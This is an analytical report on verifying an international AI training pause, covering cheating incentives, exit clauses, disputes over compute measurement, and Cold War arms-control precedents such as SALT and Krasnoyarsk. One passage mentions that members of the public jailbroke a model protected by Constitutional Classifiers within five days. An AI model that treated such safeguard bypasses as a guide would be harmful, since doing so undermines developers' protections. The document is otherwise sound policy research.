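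Agreements between near equals are harder to sustain. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, needs just 4.4 months to catch up. If the two countries are level, whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day, so how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead the cheater needs. It lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead means twelve months of full-speed progress, and it never starts if six months is enough. This is a problem for Plan A, which would hold both countries to the same cap and includes a five-year pause.

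A greater danger makes both sides more willing to sign a treaty, but it can also undermine a threat to resume racing. The risks in the game are milder than those in Gan's simulation, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race from the start and 2.3% after a compliant 36-month pause. With the simulation's numbers, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but at the baseline price of monitoring, cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. A penalty that didn't endanger the country imposing it, such as sanctions, would avoid this credibility problem.

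### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The price of monitoring is also assumed, as is the time the follower has to respond if the leader cheats, which stays at twelve months throughout the main example. If growing computing power shortens that time too, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, and it includes the money spent on monitoring but not the security risk of letting a rival inspect.

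The model's assumption about the growth of computing power has somewhat more support. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, close to the six months in the model. But the largest site is only a rough guide to a country's total. A treaty could also change the trend, and the response window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its Executive Council limit the annual production of AI chips to prevent a party from accumulating enough of them for a rapid breakout.

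Such a limit would also help when the treaty ended. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could make AI development extremely fast once the agreement dissolved. Plan A includes the mutual destruction of data centres to address this risk.

The conclusion that the window shrinks is better supported than any particular month. The window shrinks because computing power grows while capability stands still, and this happens in every variant for near equals that has a window at all.

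A pause is easier to sustain if it has a scheduled end. A follower that began cheating at month 18.9 would catch up at about month 25.8, so if the pause was due to end before then, the leader would restart in time even if it had not detected the cheating. On these numbers, a two-year pause could hold to the end, but a three-year pause could not. Two years would also deliver most of the benefit, since in the simulation the chance of catastrophe is 27% after a one-year pause, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. These figures assume that the first country to reach *F* = 1 ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%.

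### Ending a treaty because it has worked

A fixed end date may help deter cheating, but the danger may outlast it. Finke therefore surveyed how other treaties provide for their own end: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None states criteria for ending once its goal has been met. They run indefinitely or for a fixed term, and mostly set out how a state may leave when the goal has not been met.

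The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was not in the survey, came closer. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, one stage of the deal was to begin after eight years or when international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The precedent is limited because the United States abandoned the deal in 2018.

Most arms-control treaties could work without criteria for raising their limits. A country loses little by keeping a ceiling on missiles forever, because it wants them mainly in response to other countries' missiles. But a ceiling on AI training also holds back medicine, science and economic growth, so governments will want to know under what conditions they could raise it. If the treaty doesn't set those conditions, a government that wants to resume training can announce that AI has become safe, and its rival will have no agreed standard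 by which to object.

Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the ceiling, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Either condition should track the danger, leave little doubt about whether it has been met, respect the parties' sovereignty, and ideally resemble conditions that have worked before. These aims conflict. A date is easy to check but allows developers to spend the last months preparing to race. A period without serious AI incidents is fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could cause one, and a good record with permitted models is weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe.

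A test of the technology itself would track the danger more closely, but no one knows which test to use. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one of Finke's examples, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for raising the ceiling, it would have raised it too soon.

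Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the ceiling, so Finke proposes to postpone the task. The ceiling would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the draft, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states mainly to research on the ozone layer and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the Vienna Convention, the AI treaty would set limits from the start, because AI moves too quickly for them to wait.

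How long the restrictions last depends largely on what happens if the parties disagree. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date. It provides for a review conference every three years, but the consensus rule lets either the United States or China keep the restrictions in place. Under the five-year plan, either could apparently end them by rejecting both the conditions and an extension. A government should prefer the first arrangement if it mainly fears losing control of AI, and the second if it mainly fears permanently slower economic growth. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of signatories might be enough, but a treaty between two great powers has no smaller group to choose.

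### Leaving on four months' notice

A state may also want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Several of the treaties in the survey permit this if "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's "supreme interests". Finke would include such a clause with four months' notice, mainly to protect the parties from a country that never signed. If such a country obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started to build a data centre for them, the signatories would need to be free of the treaty before the data centre was finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

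Without an exit clause, the parties might be unable to leave the treaty. International law allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but in general only if the parties didn't foresee the change. Finke thinks the rise of an outside competitor might qualify. But negotiators who have discussed that possibility have foreseen it, so it is safer to write the exit into the treaty.

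Whether four months is the right length depends on the ceiling. Finke assumes a limit near what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. Sites of that size usually take much longer than four months to build, so a longer notice would still leave time to respond. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. But under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, an outsider would need only a few thousand chips, and could probably install them in an existing building in less than four months.

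A notice period also protects the parties from each other. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that a right to leave makes states more willing to join, and that a long notice period makes sudden, opportunistic departures less likely. Four months is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites. However, an open departure is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the rival can give notice on the same day and both will be free of the treaty at almost the same time. The bigger problem with a short period is that diplomats have only four months to prevent the race from resuming.

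The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a year's notice before withdrawal, which gives a departing state time to surrender its equipment, but a state might prefer to stay in the treaty and cheat. Finke expects violations to be more likely when a treaty leaves states too little sovereignty, but would still omit the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. Members could not leave that treaty for about 14 years, though Japan's departure weakens it as a precedent.

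The notice period is most dangerous when a party wants to leave because its rival is already cheating. If the victim had to comply for four more months, it would lose those months from the time it has to respond. On Gan's baseline numbers, the follower's catch-up time would then have to be at least 10.89 months to deter cheating, and it falls below that around month four of the pause. A treaty would therefore have to let a country resume immediately after a proven breach and require notice only when a country leaves for other reasons. Whether the victim could respond immediately would then depend on what counted as proof.

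## Why claims about compliance would be disputed

A government that wants to resume training because its rival has cheated must first show that the rival has cheated. Its accusation is a verification claim: a statement that a party has or has not complied, offered with evidence that the other party may contest. The rival's denial is a verification claim too. The two governments can disagree about either one in four ways:

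| Dispute over | What the parties disagree about |
|---|---|
| Facts | Whether a training run took place, how large it was and who was responsible |
| Classification | Whether the treaty's rules count it as a prohibited run |
| Sufficiency | How much doubt is acceptable when a party decides whether the other has complied |
| Consequence | What a breach allows the other party to do |

A remedy for one of these disputes may do nothing for another. For example, better sensors won't settle a dispute between two governments that agree on what happened but disagree about the penalty.

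### One data centre, four disputes

Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors have counted 20,000 chips in a data centre, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and both governments accept that the chips worked on a single project for 30 days. At full speed they would have performed

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations

But chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so they achieve only a share of their peak speed, which engineers call utilisation. If utilisation was 40%, the run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the limit of 10²⁵. If it was 15%, the run used 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is legal. The run broke the limit if utilisation was above 19.3%, and nobody can tell whether it was from the building or the number of chips.

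So far this is a dispute over facts. The accuser might argue that any competent developer would have reached 40% utilisation, and the accused might reply that its engineers were struggling with unfamiliar chips. Power meters could help in principle, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating a project's best possible utilisation, and the corresponding power use, among the open research challenges.

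Suppose both sides accept the figure of 40%, and the accused explains that 60% of the computation went into generating artificial training data with an older model. A recital in the EU's AI Act would count this computation, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which here took 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The governments could then disagree about whether the run was legal even though they agree about every operation the chips performed.

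If the evidence is inconclusive, the parties will dispute whether it is sufficient. If inspectors can say only that utilisation was between 15% and 25%, with every value equally likely, there is a 57% chance that the run broke the limit. A government that fears being overtaken may think this is enough, while the accused will call it little better than a coin toss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives 90% confidence as an example of a level that might be enough.

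False alarms would make disputes over compliance worse. If 2% of sites are in violation, and a test catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites, only about 27% of the flagged sites are in violation.

Even when a breach is admitted, the parties may disagree about who was responsible and what should happen next. The company that owns the data centre may blame a customer who rented it, and the government may blame the company. The accusing state may think it is now free to train models of any size, while the accused state offers to delete the model and thinks that is enough.

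### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations over a nuclear test ban from 1958 to 1963 were largely a dispute about how much verification would be enough. Seismometers could record an underground explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet government withdrew its offer of inspections in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

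By the end of 1962 the Soviet Union was willing to discuss inspections again. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, said the United States had reduced its request from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and had hoped the Soviet Union would raise its offer of two or three to match. Khrushchev had understood from an earlier conversation between their diplomats that the Americans might accept two to four. He replied that inspection was not really necessary and that he had agreed to two or three only for the sake of a treaty. In February 1963 the Americans came down to seven, and the Soviet Union stayed at two or three.

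Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. A rough calculation shows why seismology couldn't have supplied the answer. Suppose twelve unexplained tremors occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site when they see one. Three inspections would have a 25% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 58% chance. If three of the twelve were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 62% and 95%. Whether a 25% risk is enough to deter a secret test depends on how much the test is worth to a country and what happens if it gets caught.

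The Americans tried to base their number of inspections on the science. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), they proposed in 1960 to inspect 30% of unidentified seismic events above a certain magnitude, which they expected to mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By August 1962, better data had reduced the estimated number of such events to between 10 and 15. The 30% rule would then have required only three to five inspections, closer to the Soviet offer than to the American demand. The comparison is not exact, because by then the Americans also wanted to ban smaller tests, which are easier to confuse with earthquakes. Soviet negotiators rejected this reasoning altogether. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records Nikolai Fedorenko's complaint that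 the United States still tied the number of inspections to the number of unidentified events.

The technical estimates also changed over time. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year between 100 and 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales report, the accepted figure was about zero. Experts disagreed about how far a country could muffle a test, with estimates ranging from a factor of 10 to a factor of 300. As Daley observes, opponents of the ban could emphasise the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, and supporters could emphasise how hard the cheating would be. Both sides made technical arguments, but those arguments did not determine how much proof each side required.

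The two governments disagreed about how inspectors would work as well as how many inspections to allow, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if they had agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

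### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The Soviet worry about spies is an instance of a general problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that could secretly arm and another that wants to be sure it doesn't. A deal between them requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

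The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. If the states value the future almost as much as the present, cheating doesn't pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which a cheat stands to lose. *G* is the gain from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of the effort. With λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, monitors must catch at least a third of such efforts. If *G* is 90 instead, they must catch 78%.

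The second requirement sets a maximum for τ, because inspectors who visit a base to look for prohibited weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the maximum safe value in this example were 60%, the states could make a deal about the less valuable weapon but not about the more valuable one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum. The arming state could accept more inspection until cheating became pointless, so a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. On this theory, arms control is rare because a state can't prove its compliance without giving away other secrets, not just because states fear secret cheating.

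Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Soviet-American negotiations and in the interwar period, when Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The powers still limited battleships, which they could monitor through espionage alone.

Iraq is a striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced Washington that the programmes had stopped. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The lack of direct evidence did not reassure the agencies because Iraq was known to be good at concealment.

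*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could presume a serious violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does. That presumption was wrong in Iraq's case. A safer alternative, also from the paper, is to treat the refusal itself as a procedural breach. The accuser could then respond to the refusal without claiming to know what the other side was hiding.

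Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when the prohibited activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Frontier training is large and slow, and the buildings are hard to hide. But the same chips may also serve paying customers or analyse intelligence, and they hold the developer's most valuable code. Counting the chips should therefore be fairly acceptable, but finding out what they computed is much more sensitive. In the example above, the parties agreed on how many chips there were but disagreed about what the chips had computed.

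Geography can sometimes reduce how much inspections reveal. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in two small, remote areas, the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka. Inspectors sent there would have seen little of military value in the rest of the country. But Kennedy would not limit inspections to earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor anywhere else would be especially suspicious. States could begin by keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, as Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

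Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out part of the problem because its monitors sometimes miss a violation but never report one that didn't happen, so nobody has grounds to contest a finding. Domestic politics also matters. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to its New Books Network page, that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

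### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley thinks that progress in AI will worsen the trade-off. He imagines the United States and China declaring every training run above a threshold and letting a joint body monitor it. Even if the reports contained only totals, a series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's chips are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, the reports might reveal when the next model is due. A rival could also store them and analyse them again later with better AI systems.

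A government that fears what better analysis of its data could reveal will release less data. That leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics of the treaty in the other country will cite this doubt to demand more access, which confirms the government's fear. Better analysis can therefore make violations easier to detect and still make an agreement less likely.

Daley argues from incentives and doesn't measure how much such reports would give away. Harack and colleagues point out that inspections add no security risk if intelligence services would have discovered the same secrets anyway. Better analysis of satellite images and public records makes each report more revealing, but it also leaves fewer secrets to reveal. Daley's worry is therefore more serious for a laboratory's training methods, which outsiders can't photograph, than for the location and size of its data centres.

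He proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He regards the idea that this can be done against a determined state as conjecture.

### What inspectors could use now

Three studies written in 2024 and 2025 assess the available methods. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that physical inspections could begin immediately, while most other methods need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the most faith for the near term in methods that rely on people. Their assessments fit together roughly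 as follows:

| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites and watching them with cameras | Available now | Inspectors need access to the data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Available at short notice | Results depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
| Devices attached to existing chips, such as power meters and network taps | Several months to two years for some designs, then installation | They must work even if the operator tries to mislead them |
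| New security features inside chips | Several years | A rival can't fully check an advanced chip without destroying it |
| A neutral data centre for checking declared runs | Not yet built | Both countries must trust its security |

The studies disagree about whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects them to be effective, but Harack and colleagues would not let a treaty depend on them. The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people are involved. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a group that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the groups may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people would still have to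 build and maintain the data centres.

A bigger difficulty is that a compliant country has to prove it hasn't carried out a prohibited training run. Harack and colleagues note that the limited supply of chips helps, because chips that inspectors have accounted for can't be doing anything else. The data centre in the example has 14.4 million chip-hours available in 30 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 6.9 million of them, or 48%. If the operator can prove how more than 52% of the chip-hours were used, the remainder is too small for a prohibited run.

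That works for a single site, but ten such sites, each with a tenth of its time unexplained, would together have enough unexplained time for a run twice the permitted size. Because a developer could divide a run among many sites, all three studies propose monitoring even fairly small data centres or tracking the chips themselves.

Proving what the chips were doing is the part that exposes secrets. Harack and colleagues propose to do it in a neutral data centre, which both countries would build and guard:

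1. During the run, the chips or the network equipment produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the data and code without revealing them.
2. The developer later sends the data and code to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that they match the commitments and test whether the run obeyed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

This is close to what Daley means by filterability. One version relies on security features that some AI chips already have, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the current ones are probably hackable. The other needs new network hardware, and its cost is unknown.

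A cruder method would avoid some disputes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see the code.

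The studies' estimates of readiness rest on different assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard technical problem, in which training runs are easy to divide, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use the same technology for secret work. But their five-year estimate also assumes serious effort, which governments would have to choose to make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also assumes strong political will, but still considers a limit on training difficult to verify against a well-resourced state.

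*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only projects that occupy thousands of chips for several months, so it is a poor match for the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The data centre in the example would complete a run of that size in about 35 hours at 40% utilisation. A stricter limit on training is therefore harder to verify.

### What better technology could settle

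Technology can help most with disputes over facts. A reliable measurement of utilisation would settle most arguments about the size of a declared training run, except when the run is very close to the limit. Undeclared runs are harder because nobody can meter a data centre they haven't found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will exploit that part. Perfect meters at declared sites would therefore add little if the search for hidden sites was poor.

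Instruments could record how much computation went into pre-training and how much into generating synthetic data, but the parties would have to agree on which of these a treaty should count. Even if they define this beforehand, new methods will keep producing cases that the definition doesn't cover, as the growing use of inference already does.

The history of the nuclear test ban shows that meeting a technical standard for verification is not enough to bring about a treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the global network that experts once thought necessary. Governments still did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, for reasons that included the wish to go on testing. For AI, better instruments could turn a 57% chance of a violation into 5% or 95%,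 but governments would still have to decide what chance justified an accusation.

How to respond to a breach is also a political decision, though technology affects which responses are still useful. Daley points out that detecting a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes hardware that would block prohibited computations, which would both verify and enforce the rules. The study suggests requiring several parties to approve any use of such powers. Governments would then have to agree on who those parties are and what to do if a country removed the hardware.

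## How Soviet-American treaties handled disputed claims

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the first treaties to limit long-range nuclear missiles, two agreements of May 1972 known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles. Neither provided for on-site inspections, the issue that had divided Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963. Instead, each government monitored the other with satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, and both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide weapons from them. No court or agency had authority to rule on the findings.

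These agreements and their successors are the best historical evidence for the procedural purpose. The two governments went on building weapons and accusing each other of violations, but they settled many of the accusations using terms they had agreed on.

### Deciding what to count

American planners originally wanted to limit missiles, but around 1966 they switched to limiting launchers, meaning silos in the ground or tubes in submarines, because satellites could see them more easily. Sidney Graybeal, who oversaw compliance for the American side from 1973 to 1976, explained this at a closed hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

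The parties still needed rules for when a launcher started to count and when it stopped. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on submarines, but it had to dismantle an older launcher for each one above 740. Under procedures agreed in 1974, a new submarine's launchers began to count when it left port for sea trials, and the Soviets then had four months to finish dismantling the old ones. A launcher counted as dismantled once restoring it would take longer than building a new one. A secret list set out the physical steps this required.

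Later treaties added agreed data and counting rules. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, included an agreed database of each side's weapons by category, to be updated at least twice a year. START, the 1991 arms-reduction treaty, counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, so the parties could calculate warhead totals from the number of missiles.

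Negotiators could also clarify a treaty with agreed statements, which bound both sides. If they failed to agree, either side could issue a unilateral statement of its own view, which did not bind the other.

### The "heavy" missile

Under the Interim Agreement, neither country could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles. The Americans mainly wanted to stop the Soviet Union from putting its largest missile, the SS-9, into silos built for the smaller SS-11. They proposed to define a heavy missile by its volume, but the Soviet delegation refused to accept any definition.

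On the last day of the talks, the United States issued a unilateral statement that it would treat as heavy any missile with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service, the SS-11 (roughly 70 cubic metres). The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree.

Graybeal thought the Soviets refused because they already knew how big their next missile, the SS-19, would be. They first tested it in April 1973. The United States complained in early 1975, after analysts had worked out the missile's volume and officials had debated what to do, but it could say only that the SS-19 was inconsistent with its own statement. The SALT II negotiators later set the upper limit for light missiles at the SS-19's launch weight and payload, so the SS-19 counted as light, although the Americans had wanted to classify it as heavy.

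Some members of Congress felt misled. One asked Graybeal whether the SS-19 at least violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if it did not violate the agreement itself. Graybeal thought such presentations could explain the text but not change what the Soviets had accepted. Senator John Glenn worried that officials were repeating the mistake by taking Soviet silence about American statements on SALT II as consent.

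A precise definition can also cause problems. Graybeal wanted clear definitions of the weapons being limited, but he thought the Americans had been wise not to define "deliberate concealment" too closely. A detailed definition would have encouraged the Soviets to design around it and revealed which signals American intelligence relied on. The general wording made it easier to challenge anything suspicious.

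### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created a consultative commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, to deal with such disputes. It consisted of an American and a Soviet delegation, each led by a commissioner. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Its tasks under the treaty were to:

- consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous"
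- exchange information that either side volunteered to increase confidence
- consider unintended interference with satellites and other sensors
- agree on procedures for dismantling weapons
- consider strategic changes, amendments and further limits.

The word "ambiguous" allowed a government to ask about an activity without accusing the other of a violation. The commission had no judge and could not impose a penalty, so every settlement needed the consent of both governments.

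The Standing Consultative Commission's proceedings were private, and it could publish them only if both commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, said this did not prevent either government from making matters public. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought privacy had made the discussions more candid. The Soviets tolerated the word "cheating" in the Geneva sessions but resented it in public. They complained when American newspapers reported on alleged violations before a session in 1975, and again when the United States published a compliance report in 1978.

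On the American side, a complaint passed through several stages:

1. Intelligence analysts reported a Soviet activity that might conflict with an agreement.
2. Officials from several agencies reviewed the evidence and considered how to raise the matter without exposing intelligence sources.
3. The President decided whether to raise it.
4. The commissioner presented it in Geneva, usually after giving notice, and the two sides exchanged statements in formal and smaller meetings.
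5. The United States judged the answer for itself and either closed the matter or kept pressing.

Graybeal believed that Soviet complaints and replies also went to the top, probably to Brezhnev and the Politburo.

This process left Congress with little oversight. Its committees received any understandings reached in Geneva, but not the minutes of the meetings where officials discussed which complaints to raise. Glenn feared an administration that had worked hard to win support for a treaty would be reluctant to report violations of it. Graybeal replied that an unresolved complaint would do the treaty more harm.

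The commission spent most of its time on the details of implementation. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), its first priority was to work out the dismantling procedures, which it completed in June 1974. The Americans first raised compliance questions at the special session of January and February 1975. By Buchheim's account, complaints took up a small fraction of the commission's time and were divided about equally between the two sides, because the Soviets insisted on a rough balance.

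### Complaints and answers

The State Department's July 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the testimony, describes eight matters that the United States had raised and six that the Soviet Union had raised. The Carter administration was then trying to win Senate approval for SALT II, so it had a reason to present the record favourably. Five of the cases were:

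| Complaint | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States: the Soviets were building new silos, possibly for extra missiles | The silos were launch-control centres | Further intelligence supported the answer, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977 |
| United States: a Soviet air-defence radar appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles | The Soviets had not tested it for missile defence, and the treaty allowed radars for range safety and measurement | The activity stopped soon after the complaint |
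| United States: the Soviets had installed a missile-defence radar in Kamchatka, which was not on the American list of test ranges | A test range with a radar had existed there when the parties signed the treaty | Both sides recognised the range and agreed on rules for new ones |
| United States: the Soviets had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers | They admitted it before the Americans could complain, and gave technical reasons | They agreed not to begin sea trials of more submarines with replacement launchers until they had caught up |
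| Soviet Union: the Americans were hiding missile silos under large shelters | The shelters protected the work from the weather | The United States made them smaller in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |

The dispute over the new Soviet silos was about facts. The Interim Agreement prohibited extra missile silos but not control centres, so the Americans needed to know how the silos were being used, and better intelligence settled the question.

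The air-defence radar, part of the SA-5 system, also raised a problem of classification. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the Americans had issued a unilateral statement on its meaning, which was not binding on the Soviets. The statement exempted radars used for range safety or measurement, and the Soviets later defended their radar in much the same terms.

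In November 1978, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* defined a missile-defence radar as "tested in an ABM mode" if it tracked a long-range missile and guided an interceptor towards it, or did one of several closely related things. The parties also agreed not to use air-defence radars at test ranges to take measurements of long-range missiles in flight, so neither could give the Soviet explanation in a future dispute. The statement settled the Kamchatka question by naming two existing test ranges in each country. A country that built another range had to notify the other country within 30 days of starting certain construction work.

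It is less clear that the American complaint ended the radar tests. They stopped soon afterwards, but the Soviets may simply have finished them.

The missed deadline was the only clear violation of the commission's procedures that Graybeal knew of. He and Raymond McCrory, a CIA official, denied that it had given the Soviets more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson reported that it had, and that the Soviets had falsely claimed to have finished the work by June 1976, when it took until October. According to the State Department's 1979 report, the Soviets did finish by June. The declassified testimony does not show which date is correct.

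Graybeal considered the shelters the only legitimate Soviet complaint. Until 1972 the Americans had covered silos during construction with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 they began to use shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States never admitted a violation, but it reduced the shelters' size by almost half and eventually stopped using them. Similarly, the Soviets removed a large net from a test silo while denying that the agreement applied to it. Each government could satisfy the other without admitting guilt, which would have been harder after a public accusation.

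Some of these disputes were easy to settle because little depended on them. The State Department considered the location of the Kamchatka radar strategically insignificant. By contrast, the SS-19 was an important new weapon, and the Soviets did not give it up.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

A national missile defence would need large radars, which take years to build. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward. Radars there could detect an attack but would be of little use for directing interceptors over the interior. If either side built one elsewhere, the other would have years of warning that a national defence might follow.

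In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Work had been under way for several years, but cloud and long Arctic nights had delayed its discovery. The radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The United States raised the matter in the commission that year and made its accusation public in early 1984.

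The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed large radars to do anywhere. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), the Soviets also suggested a definition of the country's periphery that would have included the site. Both governments knew where the radar was and which way it faced, but they disagreed about how to classify it. The Americans argued that the angle of its antenna suited watching the horizon for missiles but not tracking satellites.

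Some American scientists found the Soviet explanation fairly credible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) suggested that the radar would help to aim weapons at satellites. It rejected the early-warning explanation because it assumed that Soviet planners would have chosen a more suitable location, such as the Arctic coast, where a radar would have given several more minutes of warning. But Podvig and Woolf find that the radar was built for early warning, and that the Soviets apparently put convenience ahead of the treaty when they chose the site.

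In 1987 the Soviets allowed three members of Congress to visit the radar. The visitors confirmed that its location and direction conflicted with the treaty and doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites. They also largely agreed that it could not direct a missile defence. Soviet representatives in the commission conceded that it would be poorly suited to tracking objects in space.

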